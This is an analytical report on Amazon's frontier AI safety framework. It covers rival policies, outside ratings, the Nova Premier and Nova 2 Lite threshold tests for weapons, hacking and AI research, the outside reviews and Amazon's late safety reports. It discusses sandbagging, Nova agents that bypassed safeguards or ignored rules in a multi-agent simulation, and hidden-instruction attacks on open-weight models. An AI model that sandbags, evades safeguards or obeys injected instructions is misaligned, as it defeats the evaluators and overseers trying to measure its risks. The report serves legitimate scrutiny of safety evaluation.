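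### How the Framework compares with three rivals' policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework share Amazon's basic approach of testing a model for dangerous abilities, then adding protections if it has them. The table compares the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025.

| | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
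|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | One per area | Several "AI Safety Levels" with increasing protections | Two, High and Critical | One in most areas |
| When to retest | Before a major update | At fixed intervals and after set increases in training compute | No fixed interval | No firm interval |
| Outside review | Expert red teaming; no audit of compliance | Roughly yearly review of whether staff followed the procedures | Security audits at High; outside tests of safeguards when OpenAI considers them necessary | Possible outside advice; no promised audit |
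| Duty to publish | Information on the evaluation with each frontier launch | Summaries of evaluations | Factors behind major deployment decisions | None for results; aims to inform governments in some cases |

A lower level can act as an early warning. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High already needs protections, which gives the company time to prepare for Critical. Google DeepMind mostly uses a single level but sets alert thresholds below it. Amazon's Framework has neither, so it requires no extra protection for a model just short of its threshold. The next version could then cross the threshold before Amazon has safeguards ready. Amazon can add protections earlier, as it did after outside testers raised a concern about Nova 2 Lite, but the Framework does not require it to.

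OpenAI and Anthropic also have more people overseeing the decision than Amazon, whose reports go to executives. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by management. Anthropic's board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards.

Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluation for every frontier launch, which is a firmer commitment than Google DeepMind's. But the promise is easy to keep, because Amazon does not say how much information it must include and may put it in a service card instead of a separate Framework report.

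These policies keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy in 2026, beginning with version 3.0 in February. In that version, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, which brought it closer to Amazon, which had promised only to delay deployment. By June, OpenAI had a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older policy, and *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares both with Anthropic's policy. The table's comparison of levels and audits may therefore be out of date for Amazon's rivals, most likely for Anthropic.

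### How outsiders have rated the text

Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted parts. They took the criteria largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they expected low scores. Amazon's overall score of 18% was the median of the twelve companies.

| | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 |
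|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 16% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 23% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 22% | 49% | 35% | 11% | 20% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

Amazon did worst at identifying risks because it did not explain why it chose its three areas or why it left out persuasion and other loss-of-control risks. The Ergo tests address part of this criticism, though there is no evidence that Amazon was responding to SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues also criticize Amazon for setting only one threshold per area and for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent only as "severe public safety risks".

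Amazon scored 74% for security measures that protect models from theft, the highest of the twelve companies. It earned this score by giving specific details, such as the encryption standards it uses, and by using mathematical proofs to check critical software. This is a strength for Nova, whose weights Amazon keeps secret. But many of the measures protect Amazon's whole business, and the text does not list the extra measures Amazon would add if a model crossed a threshold.

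The governance score combines very different results. Amazon received 75% for its process for deciding whether to launch, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems generous, since Amazon identifies the final decision-makers only as "senior leadership". Amazon received 0% for internal audit, board oversight and protecting employees who report violations.

These scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful staff and a short policy could score below a careless company with a detailed one. The scores also reflect whether a policy includes a process, not the quality of that process. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third. The specific omissions, which readers can check against Amazon's text, matter more than the exact percentages.

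Broader rankings are less useful for assessing the Framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind in an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index covers safety frameworks along with other matters, such as risk assessment and governance, and apparently does not grade Amazon.

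Amazon does not appear to have replied publicly to SaferAI's assessment. It could answer several of the criticisms with little effort by publishing the framework's current text with a dated list of changes and a figure for "material uplift". If Amazon set a figure, a test result that reached it could delay a launch, which may be why it hasn't given one.

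## Threshold tests of Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite

Amazon has published results from testing two models against the Framework's thresholds: Nova Premier in July 2025 and Nova 2 Lite in January 2026. Both reports conclude that the model stayed below the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and that it was safe to release. The evidence is convincing for AI research, weaker for cyberattacks and weakest for weapons, where outside experts found problems with both models.

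### The benchmark scores side by side

Each report combines automated benchmarks with tests that involve people. The table gives the main automated results, with Nova Pro (December 2024) as the baseline. A higher score means greater ability, except in the last row, where it means automated judges flagged more behavior for review.

| Test | What it measures | Items | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
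|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 1,273 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge related to chemical weapons | 408 | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the fix for an error in a lab procedure | 108 | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding and correcting such errors in free text | 800 | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology lab work | Not given | 15% | 30% | 29% |
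| Cybench, unguided | Solving hacking challenges | 40 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided | The same, with the task split into steps | 40 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Multi-agent simulation | Scenarios with flagged behavior | 100 | 33% | 56% | Not reported |

Most of the improvement in laboratory troubleshooting came with Nova Premier, and Nova 2 Lite matched it at a fraction of the price. Nova 2 Lite also scored higher on chemistry and solved more hacking challenges. On the weapons benchmarks, Amazon reported Nova 2 Lite's best result from three reasoning settings, which is the right choice for a safety test but slightly raises its scores relative to Nova Premier's.

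Neither report gives margins of error, though Nova Premier's technical report includes a formula for them. The WMDP-Chem score rose from 66% to 71%, but extending that formula to the difference between two scores gives a margin of about six percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance.

The reports also leave out rival models' scores. The Framework calls for assessing how much a model adds to the tools people already have, which a comparison with Amazon's own older models cannot show.

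### What the weapons benchmarks can rule out

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as pathogen handling and toxin synthesis. Its creators removed sensitive information before releasing it, so a high score shows knowledge of the surrounding science but not the ability to guide someone to a weapon. A very low score would have been reassuring, but Nova Premier answered 84% of the biology questions correctly, against 25% for guessing. The test therefore did little to rule out that ability.

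In the Premier report, Krishna and colleagues call the WMDP scores typical of frontier models, which they say generally score between 40% and 90%. Almost any recent model would fall in that range, and a typical score would be reassuring only if typical models were known to be safe.

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench come closer to measuring practical help because both involve mistakes in laboratory procedures. Krishna and colleagues write that Nova Premier cut "execution-order errors" on ProtocolQA by roughly a third. The published scores show a smaller improvement, with the share of wrong answers falling from 66% to 52%, or by about a fifth. The one-third figure may cover only one kind of error, but Krishna and colleagues don't explain it.

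The most worrying benchmark result is on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory work. Nova 2 Lite scored 29%, while expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access. In the Nova 2 Lite report, Krishna and colleagues give the experts' score to show how hard the test is, but don't point out that their model beat it. Nova Premier had scored 30%, but its own report left out the test, so readers learned this only from the Nova 2 Lite report.

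Both models beat experts on written questions, which suggests that they may meet the first part of the Framework's weapons threshold, "expert-level" instruction, for some virology problems. This result does not show that either model could help a beginner make a weapon, because the beginner would still have to ask the right questions, get materials and carry out the work. Testing whether the models could make a non-expert succeed would require studies with people.

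Amazon added a chemistry test for Nova 2 Lite that measures both ability and refusals. Experts collected images of the structures of 105 chemicals, some dangerous, some safe and some contested, and wrote questions about each. The model had to recognize the chemical, decide whether to answer and get the answer right. Nova 2 Lite's accuracy was between Nova Pro's and Nova Premier's, and it handled dangerous questions more safely than Premier. The report shows these results in a chart without stating the numbers.

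### Nemesys's study of Nova Premier

For the Premier report, Nemesys Insights, the firm that had tested the first Nova models on radiological and nuclear material, tested the model on biology. It chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Three experts scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety risk.

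Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 61%, which implies that the set contained about 72 such prompts. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, but even at the low end, the model would have answered half of the prompts it should have refused.

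The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, where a lower risk score is safer. An average is a poor summary of danger, since one very harmful answer can matter more than 50 harmless ones. The report doesn't give the highest risk score or the number of answers above any level.

Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier "routinely" showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. This supports Amazon's verdict only in that the model did not meet the full definition. The finding is still uncomfortable for Amazon, whose abstract states in bold type that the model is safe for public release. The 61% failure rate also contrasts sharply with the scores of over 95% that AWS later published for Nova 2 Lite on AWS's own prompts. The models and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that a safety score depends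 heavily on who writes the test.

Nemesys graded answers, but nobody tried to complete a task with them, so the study was not one of the controlled trials that Amazon calls uplift studies in the Framework. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory and promise more rigorous studies for later models.

### The larger study of Nova 2 Lite

Amazon kept that promise, at least on the size of the study. Nemesys's study of Nova 2 Lite involved nearly 800 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that the model was below the overall threshold, but that people who used it produced better scientific and technical work when planning a radiological attack. Krishna and colleagues call this a "meaningful performance uplift".

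Amazon does not say how large the uplift was, which is the most important number missing from either report. It also does not describe the participants' expertise, the tasks, the scoring or the size of the group without the model. It calls the work both an uplift study and a red-teaming exercise, so it is unclear whether all 800 people took part in the controlled comparison.

Even a study of this size could miss a real effect. Suppose Nemesys divided 800 people equally among the four kinds of weapon, and gave the model to half of the people in each group. That would put 100 people on each side of each comparison. If about 10% of them succeeded at the task, the margin of error on the difference would be:

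1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.08

A true uplift of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Nemesys may have used a more sensitive measure, such as expert grades for each plan, but readers can't check whether it did.

The phrase "overall CBRN threshold" also needs explaining. The Framework's threshold concerns help with producing and deploying "a CBRN weapon", so a model could cross it through radiological weapons alone. Good results for chemical and biological weapons shouldn't offset a bad one for radiological material. Amazon could reasonably reply that a better plan is only one step toward a weapon, and that nobody showed a non-expert completing the rest. But that defense depends on a distinction between "meaningful" uplift, which Nemesys found, and "material" uplift, which would count toward crossing the threshold, and the report defines neither term.

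Amazon responded by adding to its safety filters and increasing its monitoring of relevant topics. But Krishna and colleagues do not report a follow-up study of whether the new filters removed the uplift.

### Cyberattacks

Nova 2 Lite scored over 85% on CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET, two tests of security knowledge, matching or slightly beating the earlier Nova models. Cybench is a more revealing benchmark, with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges in which a model must find a secret string by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a program.

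Krishna and colleagues describe Nova 2 Lite's improvement over Nova Premier on Cybench as a "7.5% performance uplift". The figure is in percentage points, so readers might not realize that the unguided score quadrupled, from one solved challenge to four. The guided score doubled, from three to six. Three more solved challenges are too few to show how much better the new model is at hacking, and most of the gain came on the easier ones.

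The descriptions of individual attempts help explain the scores. Nova 2 Lite identified an encryption key that used a prime number where the method requires the product of two primes, then wrote a program to recover the message. In another challenge, it found a memory flaw and located the relevant data but did not produce a working attack. Nova Premier had shown similar limits. It unpacked a compressed program and retrieved the flag, but when a challenge needed several linked steps, it usually described the approach without carrying it out.

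Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams carried out the human tests of Nova Premier. They guided the model through writing malware designed to evade detection, and asked it to find since-fixed security flaws in old versions of open-source software. The second exercise is a clever way to simulate the discovery of new flaws, because the testers already know what is there. However, Amazon's report doesn't give the number of flaws found, projects examined or people involved. Amazon says the model's guardrails worked, but that doesn't show what the model could do without them.

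For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon moved to Hack The Box, a service that provides practice networks for security specialists to break into. Some of the challenges were private, so the model could not have learned their solutions in training. Amazon connected the model to an agent running on a computer with hacking tools and tested it in three ways:

1. The model worked alone.
2. Where it failed, testers gave it more information about the scenario.
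3. A person worked with the model interactively.

This design is better than the earlier one because it includes the situation the threshold describes, in which a model helps a human attacker. But the only quantitative result is ambiguous. Krishna and colleagues report a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in cloud security testing, which may mean that people improved by less than 10% when they used the model, or that the model came within 10% of human performance. Only the first would be reassuring. They don't report the number of testers or networks, which would help settle the question.

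The report also describes the threshold inconsistently. It calls the attacker a "non-expert" in one place and, like the Framework, a moderately skilled person in another. A model might help a junior security analyst considerably but be useless to a beginner, so a test with only beginners could miss the danger.

### Automated AI research

The threshold for AI research requires a model to replace human researchers completely. Amazon tested both models on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that METR developed. A model works alone in a sealed-off computing environment, edits code, runs experiments and submits a result. The two reports describe the same three tasks:

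| Task | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a language model with a damaged embedding, the part that converts text into numbers | Worked out the model's dimensions from error messages, but its submission failed | Tried to copy weights from a smaller model, but the sizes did not match |
| Make a training program faster without changing the final model | Found several likely improvements and ran into configuration problems | Reached a valid solution by trial and error |
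| Build a model that fills in missing words, using only a few permitted operations | Produced a working model that did no better than the starting one | Tried several designs but overlooked the need to train them |

Nova 2 Lite did better on the second task and apparently worse on the other two. In the repair task, it failed on the kind of size mismatch that Nova Premier had got past. So the newer model was not clearly better at research, despite its much higher scores in mathematics and science.

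Neither report gives numerical scores across the benchmark or the number of attempts each model made. RE-Bench was designed to compare AI agents with human experts, but both reports omit the human results. These omissions would be serious if the models had come close to the threshold. But a model that leaves out the training step when asked to build a network is far from able to replace a research staff, and a few more runs would probably not change that conclusion.

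Amazon's multi-agent simulation tested behavior as well as ability. In each of 100 rounds, one AI model generated a scenario, such as a research project in cybersecurity or data science. Several copies of the Nova model then worked together or competed, each with its own role and only part of the information. Other AI models judged whether the copies used tools unsafely, bypassed safeguards or ignored the simulation's rules.

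The judges flagged something in 56% of scenarios with Nova Premier and 33% with Nova Pro. Among individual agents, the rates were 32.2% and 17.4%. With 100 rounds for each model, the 23-point difference in scenario rates has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier's more complex interactions gave the judges more to flag. They add that none of the behavior crossed a threshold. This is true but not very informative, because a model could routinely ignore safeguards without being able to automate AI research.

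The introduction to the Nova 2 Lite report still lists "multi-agent stress tests" among its methods, but the report gives no results for them. This is disappointing because the simulation was one of the few tests in which the newer of two Nova models had done clearly worse. Amazon may have dropped it because the judges were unreliable or because the scenarios had little to do with the threshold, but the report should have briefly explained why.

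### What METR and Nemesys contributed

METR reviewed Amazon's tests of AI research ability but apparently did not run its own. For Nova Premier, it read complete records of six RE-Bench tasks and logs from the multi-agent simulation. It also re-scored the submissions by hand after removing problems caused by the software around the model. Each solution either failed or fell well short of the reference solution. METR found no sign that refusals were hiding an ability, and saw no sabotage, strategic deception or cheating on the scoring.

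METR's review of Nova 2 Lite relied mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and standard benchmark scores. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out a severe failure to draw out the model's abilities, and to set an upper limit on how long the company had used the model internally before release. Amazon has published neither the information nor the upper limit.

The Nova 2 Lite report quotes METR's statement that the model does not cross the threshold for AI research and that Amazon's results do not "severely underestimate" the model's current risks in that area. The statement does not rule out a moderate underestimate, and it does not address weapons or cyberattacks.

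Both of Amazon's reports overstate the external reviews by saying that the reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release. METR assessed only AI research, Nemesys assessed only weapons, and neither report names an outside reviewer for cyberattacks. An accurate summary would say that two organizations each placed the model below one threshold, and that one of them also found a meaningful uplift.

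Neither report cites a separate account in which METR or Nemesys describes its assessment. Nemesys's findings appear only in Amazon's summary, which gives one paragraph to the study of nearly 800 people. Both reports call the two organizations "independent auditors", which suggests more independence and disclosure than the reports describe. A financial auditor decides which records to examine and signs an opinion that investors can read. METR worked mostly from material that Amazon selected, and neither report includes a signed statement from Nemesys.

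### From the scores to "safe for public release"

Neither report gives a score that would have counted as a failure, so readers can't tell whether 40% on the virology test or 15 solved Cybench challenges would have stopped either release. In the Premier report, Krishna and colleagues write that the definition of each threshold "is based on results from evaluations". They probably mean that they used the results to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold, though read literally, the sentence means that Amazon set the thresholds after it saw the scores.

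Setting a cut-off in advance matters because a failure is easy to explain away afterward. The reports similarly present a model's mistakes as good behavior in several places. In one challenge, Nova 2 Lite said that a program stored a value in four bytes when the answer was eight. Krishna and colleagues write that this "avoided completing the final flag extraction step", which makes the error sound like a precaution. The error provides no lasting protection because a better model would not make it.

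They explain Nova Premier's failures in a similar way. They write that the model tended to stop early on the code-breaking challenges, probably because of its safety training rather than a lack of technical knowledge. In another challenge, a content filter blocked the model before it could finish an attack. If these explanations are right, Nova Premier's score of one in 40 understates what it could do without safeguards.

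That is a problem because capability tests are meant to determine whether a model has dangerous capabilities, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon says in its answers to the OECD questionnaire that it measures Nova's maximal capabilities, but the Premier tests do not fit that description very well.

METR noted that filters were active during the simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards turned off, to help rule out "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability. The Nova 2 Lite report does not mention whether Amazon followed this advice. Its section on weapons credits Amazon's "existing safety systems" for the results on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which suggests that those systems were on during the study and that the radiological uplift appeared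 despite them.

The testers tried harder with Nova 2 Lite, using different reasoning levels, supplying extra context and letting people help the model. Even so, it solved only four of 40 hacking challenges without guidance, despite scoring 91.0% on competition mathematics. Nova 2 Lite may be bad at hacking, it may have refused some tasks, or the software around it may have made poor use of its abilities. Amazon could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the number of refusals and the number of attempts at each challenge.

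Neither report mentions testing a version of the model that Amazon had retrained to stop refusing, which would be a stricter test. This omission was already a weakness for Nova Premier, and it mattered more by December 2025, when AWS launched Nova Forge, which lets customers train their own versions of Nova. Forge customers' access is restricted, but their versions may refuse less often than the one Amazon tested.

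None of this shows that Amazon should have withheld either model. The cyber verdict is probably right because the Cybench scores are low, even allowing for filters. For weapons, the published evidence is too limited to be very confident either way. Amazon and Nemesys have seen the details of the larger study, and their conclusion may rest on good reasons they chose not to publish.

### Whether the results cover Nova Act

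Nova Act, Amazon's browser agent, runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. Krishna and colleagues therefore describe the Nova 2 Lite results as "also indicative" for the model behind Nova Act. This modest claim is reasonable for some of the tests.

Nova 2 Lite's results are the best guide to Nova Act's on tests of knowledge. Training a model to click buttons and fill in forms is unlikely to teach it much virology or chemistry, so Nova Act's WMDP scores would probably be close to Nova 2 Lite's. The results are also a good guide for AI research, where Nova 2 Lite was far below the threshold.

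The inference is weaker for cyberattacks. At launch, Amazon advertised that the service was 90% reliable on browser tasks that early customers had built, so the extra training presumably made the model better at operating websites, a skill attackers also use. The web challenges that Krishna and colleagues describe used command-line tools and program code. Neither those challenges nor the Hack The Box tests show what a specialized browser agent could do on a live page.

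Refusals may not carry over to Nova Act either, since further training can weaken a model's safety behavior even when the new data is harmless. Nova Act may also run behind different filters. Nemesys probably tested Nova 2 Lite with its safeguards on, in which case the results depend partly on protections Nova Act may not share.

Krishna and colleagues write that the Framework requires a risk assessment for "every release". By that standard, results from a related model are a sensible starting point but do not replace a test of Nova Act. Rerunning the automated benchmarks would have taken little work, since Amazon already had the questions and the software. If Nova Act's scores had matched the related model's, Amazon would have had a much better argument for relying on that model's human studies, which cost more to run.

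### Ergo's missing results

Amazon called a Framework report on Ergo "upcoming" when it released the model, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* reports that Amazon also assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behavior and privacy. These checks are useful, but they do not measure whether Ergo helps people build weapons or break into networks.

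The benchmark scores Amazon published at launch give a rough indication of Ergo's ability to do AI research. Ergo scored 24.5 on FrontierML, which Amazon lists under science and machine learning, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.1. Ergo is therefore unlikely to be the first model to automate AI research. The published benchmarks don't provide similar reassurance about weapons, and Ergo is strong at coding, so its cyber results are particularly important.

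Even an exact repeat of the Nova tests would not be adequate for Ergo. Amazon added filters to Nova 2 Lite after the radiological finding, but it cannot add them to downloaded copies of Ergo. Ergo's testers should therefore have used a version without filters and retrained it to remove refusals, because some users will do the same.

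## When safety reports appeared at Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Amazon published results on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research for each of its two tested Nova models about two months after the model went on general sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish such results on the day they release a model, although OpenAI and Google both had late or missing reports in the first half of 2025.

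In this comparison, the lag is the number of days from a model's general availability to the first public report of its severe-risk results:

lag = publication date − date of general availability

A lag of zero means customers got the model and the results on the same day. Assurances that the model is safe and descriptions of tests without their outcomes don't count as results.

The lag measures how long people outside the company waited for test results, not when the company ran the tests. If Amazon followed its rule of testing before deployment, it knew Nova 2 Lite's results before the launch.

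### The wait for Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite

According to AWS, Nova 2 Lite launched on 2 December 2025. The Framework report is dated 27 January 2026, 56 days later. The team submitted the report to a preprint server on that date, and the server usually takes a day or two to post a submission, so the public may have waited slightly longer.

The team submitted its safety report on Nova Premier on 7 July 2025, 68 days after AWS opened the model to Bedrock customers on 30 April. Krishna and colleagues call the report the "first system-card-style disclosure" of Premier's performance against the thresholds, so an earlier version is unlikely. Amazon's technical report on Premier described specialists' work on weapons but gave no results, so it is not counted here as the safety report. This delay was 12 days shorter than the first, but two cases are too few to show that Amazon is getting faster.

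Customers had already been using the model for weeks when the reports appeared. Someone who read only the reports' conclusion, that the model is safe for public release, might think it had not yet launched.

Neither report dates its tests. This matters most for the finding of radiological uplift that led Amazon to strengthen Nova 2 Lite's filters and monitoring. Krishna and colleagues do not say when Nemesys finished the study or when Amazon changed the filters. If Amazon made the change in January, people used the weaker version for several weeks. Given the Framework's rule on testing before deployment, it seems more likely that the change came before 2 December and every customer had the stronger protection.

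Part of the delay was probably the time needed to write the report. The Nova 2 Lite report cites a web page that the team consulted on 2 December, the day of the launch, so the text was still unfinished then. Amazon also had to get a statement from METR and, presumably, approval from its own lawyers. Its rivals also have lawyers and outside testers, but they generally finish their reports by launch.

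Amazon finishes other safety documents in time for launch. AWS announced service cards for the first Nova models in December 2024, the month it released them, and its card for Nova 2 Lite applies to the release that was current on launch day. Buyers of Nova 2 Lite could therefore get a card on toxic and biased answers that was current at launch, but they had to wait eight weeks for the results on weapons. The Framework requires Amazon to publish information about an evaluation in connection with the launch but sets no deadline.

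### Nova 2 Pro and Omni stayed in preview

General availability also determines whether Amazon has promised a report. In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues promised to publish reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". They described Nova 2 Lite as the generally available model in the Nova 2 series. Nova 2 Pro and Omni were not generally available, although AWS offered early access to both through Nova Forge.

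Amazon does not appear to have published a Framework report on either model. It began winding down Omni in July 2026, so that model may be retired without ever leaving preview, in which case no report would have been required. It is less clear whether Pro required one, because neither Amazon nor press coverage of the wind-down makes clear whether Pro ever left preview.

There is a reasonable case for treating previews differently, because a company can choose who takes part, watch how they use the model and end their access if something goes wrong. Early users may also find faults that the company's own testers missed. But Amazon's promise doesn't limit how long a preview can last or how many customers can take part. It also exempted Nova 2 Pro, which is the most capable Nova model, so its results would have been the most informative.

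Amazon may still have tested the two models, since it may consider testing necessary for a preview but publish safety reports only at general availability.

### Release and publication dates at the four companies

Google often lets anyone use a model for months before declaring it generally available, so the table starts from the day the public, or any paying subscriber, could first use each model. For Amazon's three models, that was also the day of general availability. The rivals' models are a selection from around the dates of Amazon's Nova releases and reports, plus a few relevant to specific points below.

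| Company | Model | Open to the public | First severe-risk results | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 34 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | None |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| **Amazon** | **Nova Premier** | **30 April 2025** | **7 July 2025** | **68** |
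| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (open weights) | 5 August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 7 August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 November 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Same day | 0 |
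| **Amazon** | **Nova 2 Lite** | **2 December 2025** | **27 January 2026** | **56** |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 February 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| **Amazon** | **Ergo (open weights)** | **1 December 2026** | **None by early December** | **Still open** |

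Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a late safety report. When journalists asked for the report, Google replied that the release was experimental and documentation would follow. Google published a short model card after 22 days, but critics pointed out that it did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller version followed on 28 April. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitment it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it had kept its commitments.

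Google did not declare Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available until 17 June, 50 days after the results appeared. Amazon measures its own duty to publish from general availability, and by that standard Google was early. This is a good reason to distrust any publication promise that depends on a label the company controls. Google has since published results with its previews, so the label matters less.

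GPT-4.1 has no reporting lag to measure because OpenAI never issued a system card for it. A spokesperson said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That was defensible, since o3, which was stronger at reasoning, came out two days later with a card. But programmers could build on GPT-4.1 from the day it was released, and OpenAI had decided for itself which models count as frontier. Amazon did better with Premier, since it did publish a report, though late.

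Deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is a milder case. OpenAI first sold it to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and published the system card when it extended access to cheaper plans. As with Amazon's previews, the first paying users did not have the safety results.

Anthropic published its safety report on release day for every model in the table, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that Amazon lists as a rival to Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI also published the card for GPT-5 Mini, another listed rival, on release day. A general industry delay in reporting on small models therefore can't explain Amazon's 56-day lag.

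A card published on launch day comes too late for outsiders to influence the launch, and the wish to have it ready may shorten the testing. METR, for example, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. Taking two more months could produce a better report, but Amazon's report still omitted the test dates and the size of the radiological uplift.

### What Amazon disclosed when it released Ergo

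On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced Ergo and released its weights for download. The safety section of the announcement, which eTeknix reprints, refers readers to an AI Service Card and an "upcoming Frontier Model Safety Report". Amazon gave no date for the report. If it followed the announcement by 56 days, as the report for Nova 2 Lite did, it would appear on 26 January 2027.

Amazon's announcement describes Ergo's ordinary behavior but gives no success rates. Amazon tested Ergo on harmful content, agentic behavior and privacy, checking both that it declines what it should and that it still helps with legitimate requests. According to Amazon, Ergo consistently refuses harmful requests, even when a user presents them as role-play or fiction or claims to have authority. In isolated test environments, Amazon checked that Ergo asks before taking dangerous actions and carries out safe ones without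 asking. Amazon also trained Ergo to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

The announcement is vaguer about severe risks. Amazon writes that it ran the tests of ordinary behavior "before release". It also says it worked with specialized firms to evaluate Ergo under the Framework, but doesn't name the firms or give a date. The past tense suggests that this work was complete, as the Framework required. Amazon reported that both Nova models stayed below the thresholds, but the announcement doesn't include such a statement about Ergo. Amazon could easily have included one if the tests had gone well, and it may have done so in the service card.

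### Why the order matters more for open weights

A late report on a hosted model can still do some good. If a virologist read the Nova 2 Lite report in January and noticed a danger that Amazon had missed, Amazon could tighten a filter the same week or take the model off Bedrock. Either change would reach every customer at once.

With Ergo, Amazon could remove the files from Amazon's page on Hugging Face, but it could not delete the copies that people had already made. The smallest version is 626 gigabytes, or 5,008 gigabits. On a connection of one gigabit per second, it would take about 83 minutes to download:

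5,008 / 60 ≈ 83

Outside criticism could prevent harm only before the release, when Amazon's results were not public. Few people own machines that can run a model of this size, which reduces the danger, but companies and well-funded criminals can rent them.

OpenAI had faced the same problem with gpt-oss sixteen months earlier and handled it better. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be withdrawn once they are released. OpenAI also retrained the model to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking, measured the result, and published its findings on the day of release.

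The best defense of Amazon is that Ergo probably added little to what people could already download. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 77.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE against Ergo's 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, Kimi scored 63.3 and Ergo 46.2. Ergo scored higher on some other tests, including Amazon's internal one for software engineering, but an attacker looking for a coding model already had a good alternative. This argument is fairly convincing for hacking, since coding and hacking skills overlap, but much weaker for biology, because neither benchmark measures knowledge of pathogens.

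Customers who run Ergo themselves also need the results early. According to the announcement that eTeknix reprints, they are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their own deployments. Knowing which dangerous abilities Amazon had found would help them do this, but they had no Framework report to work from on launch day.

Recent tests suggest that this is a practical concern. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Within 15 attempts, hidden instructions compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that companies hosting an open-weight model want to know that it has reasonable alignment by default.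 iAfrica gives no figure for Ergo, which may be much better than Nvidia's model. Amazon says it trained Ergo to resist such attacks, but a buyer can't compare that claim with either percentage.

### What California's SB 53 requires at release

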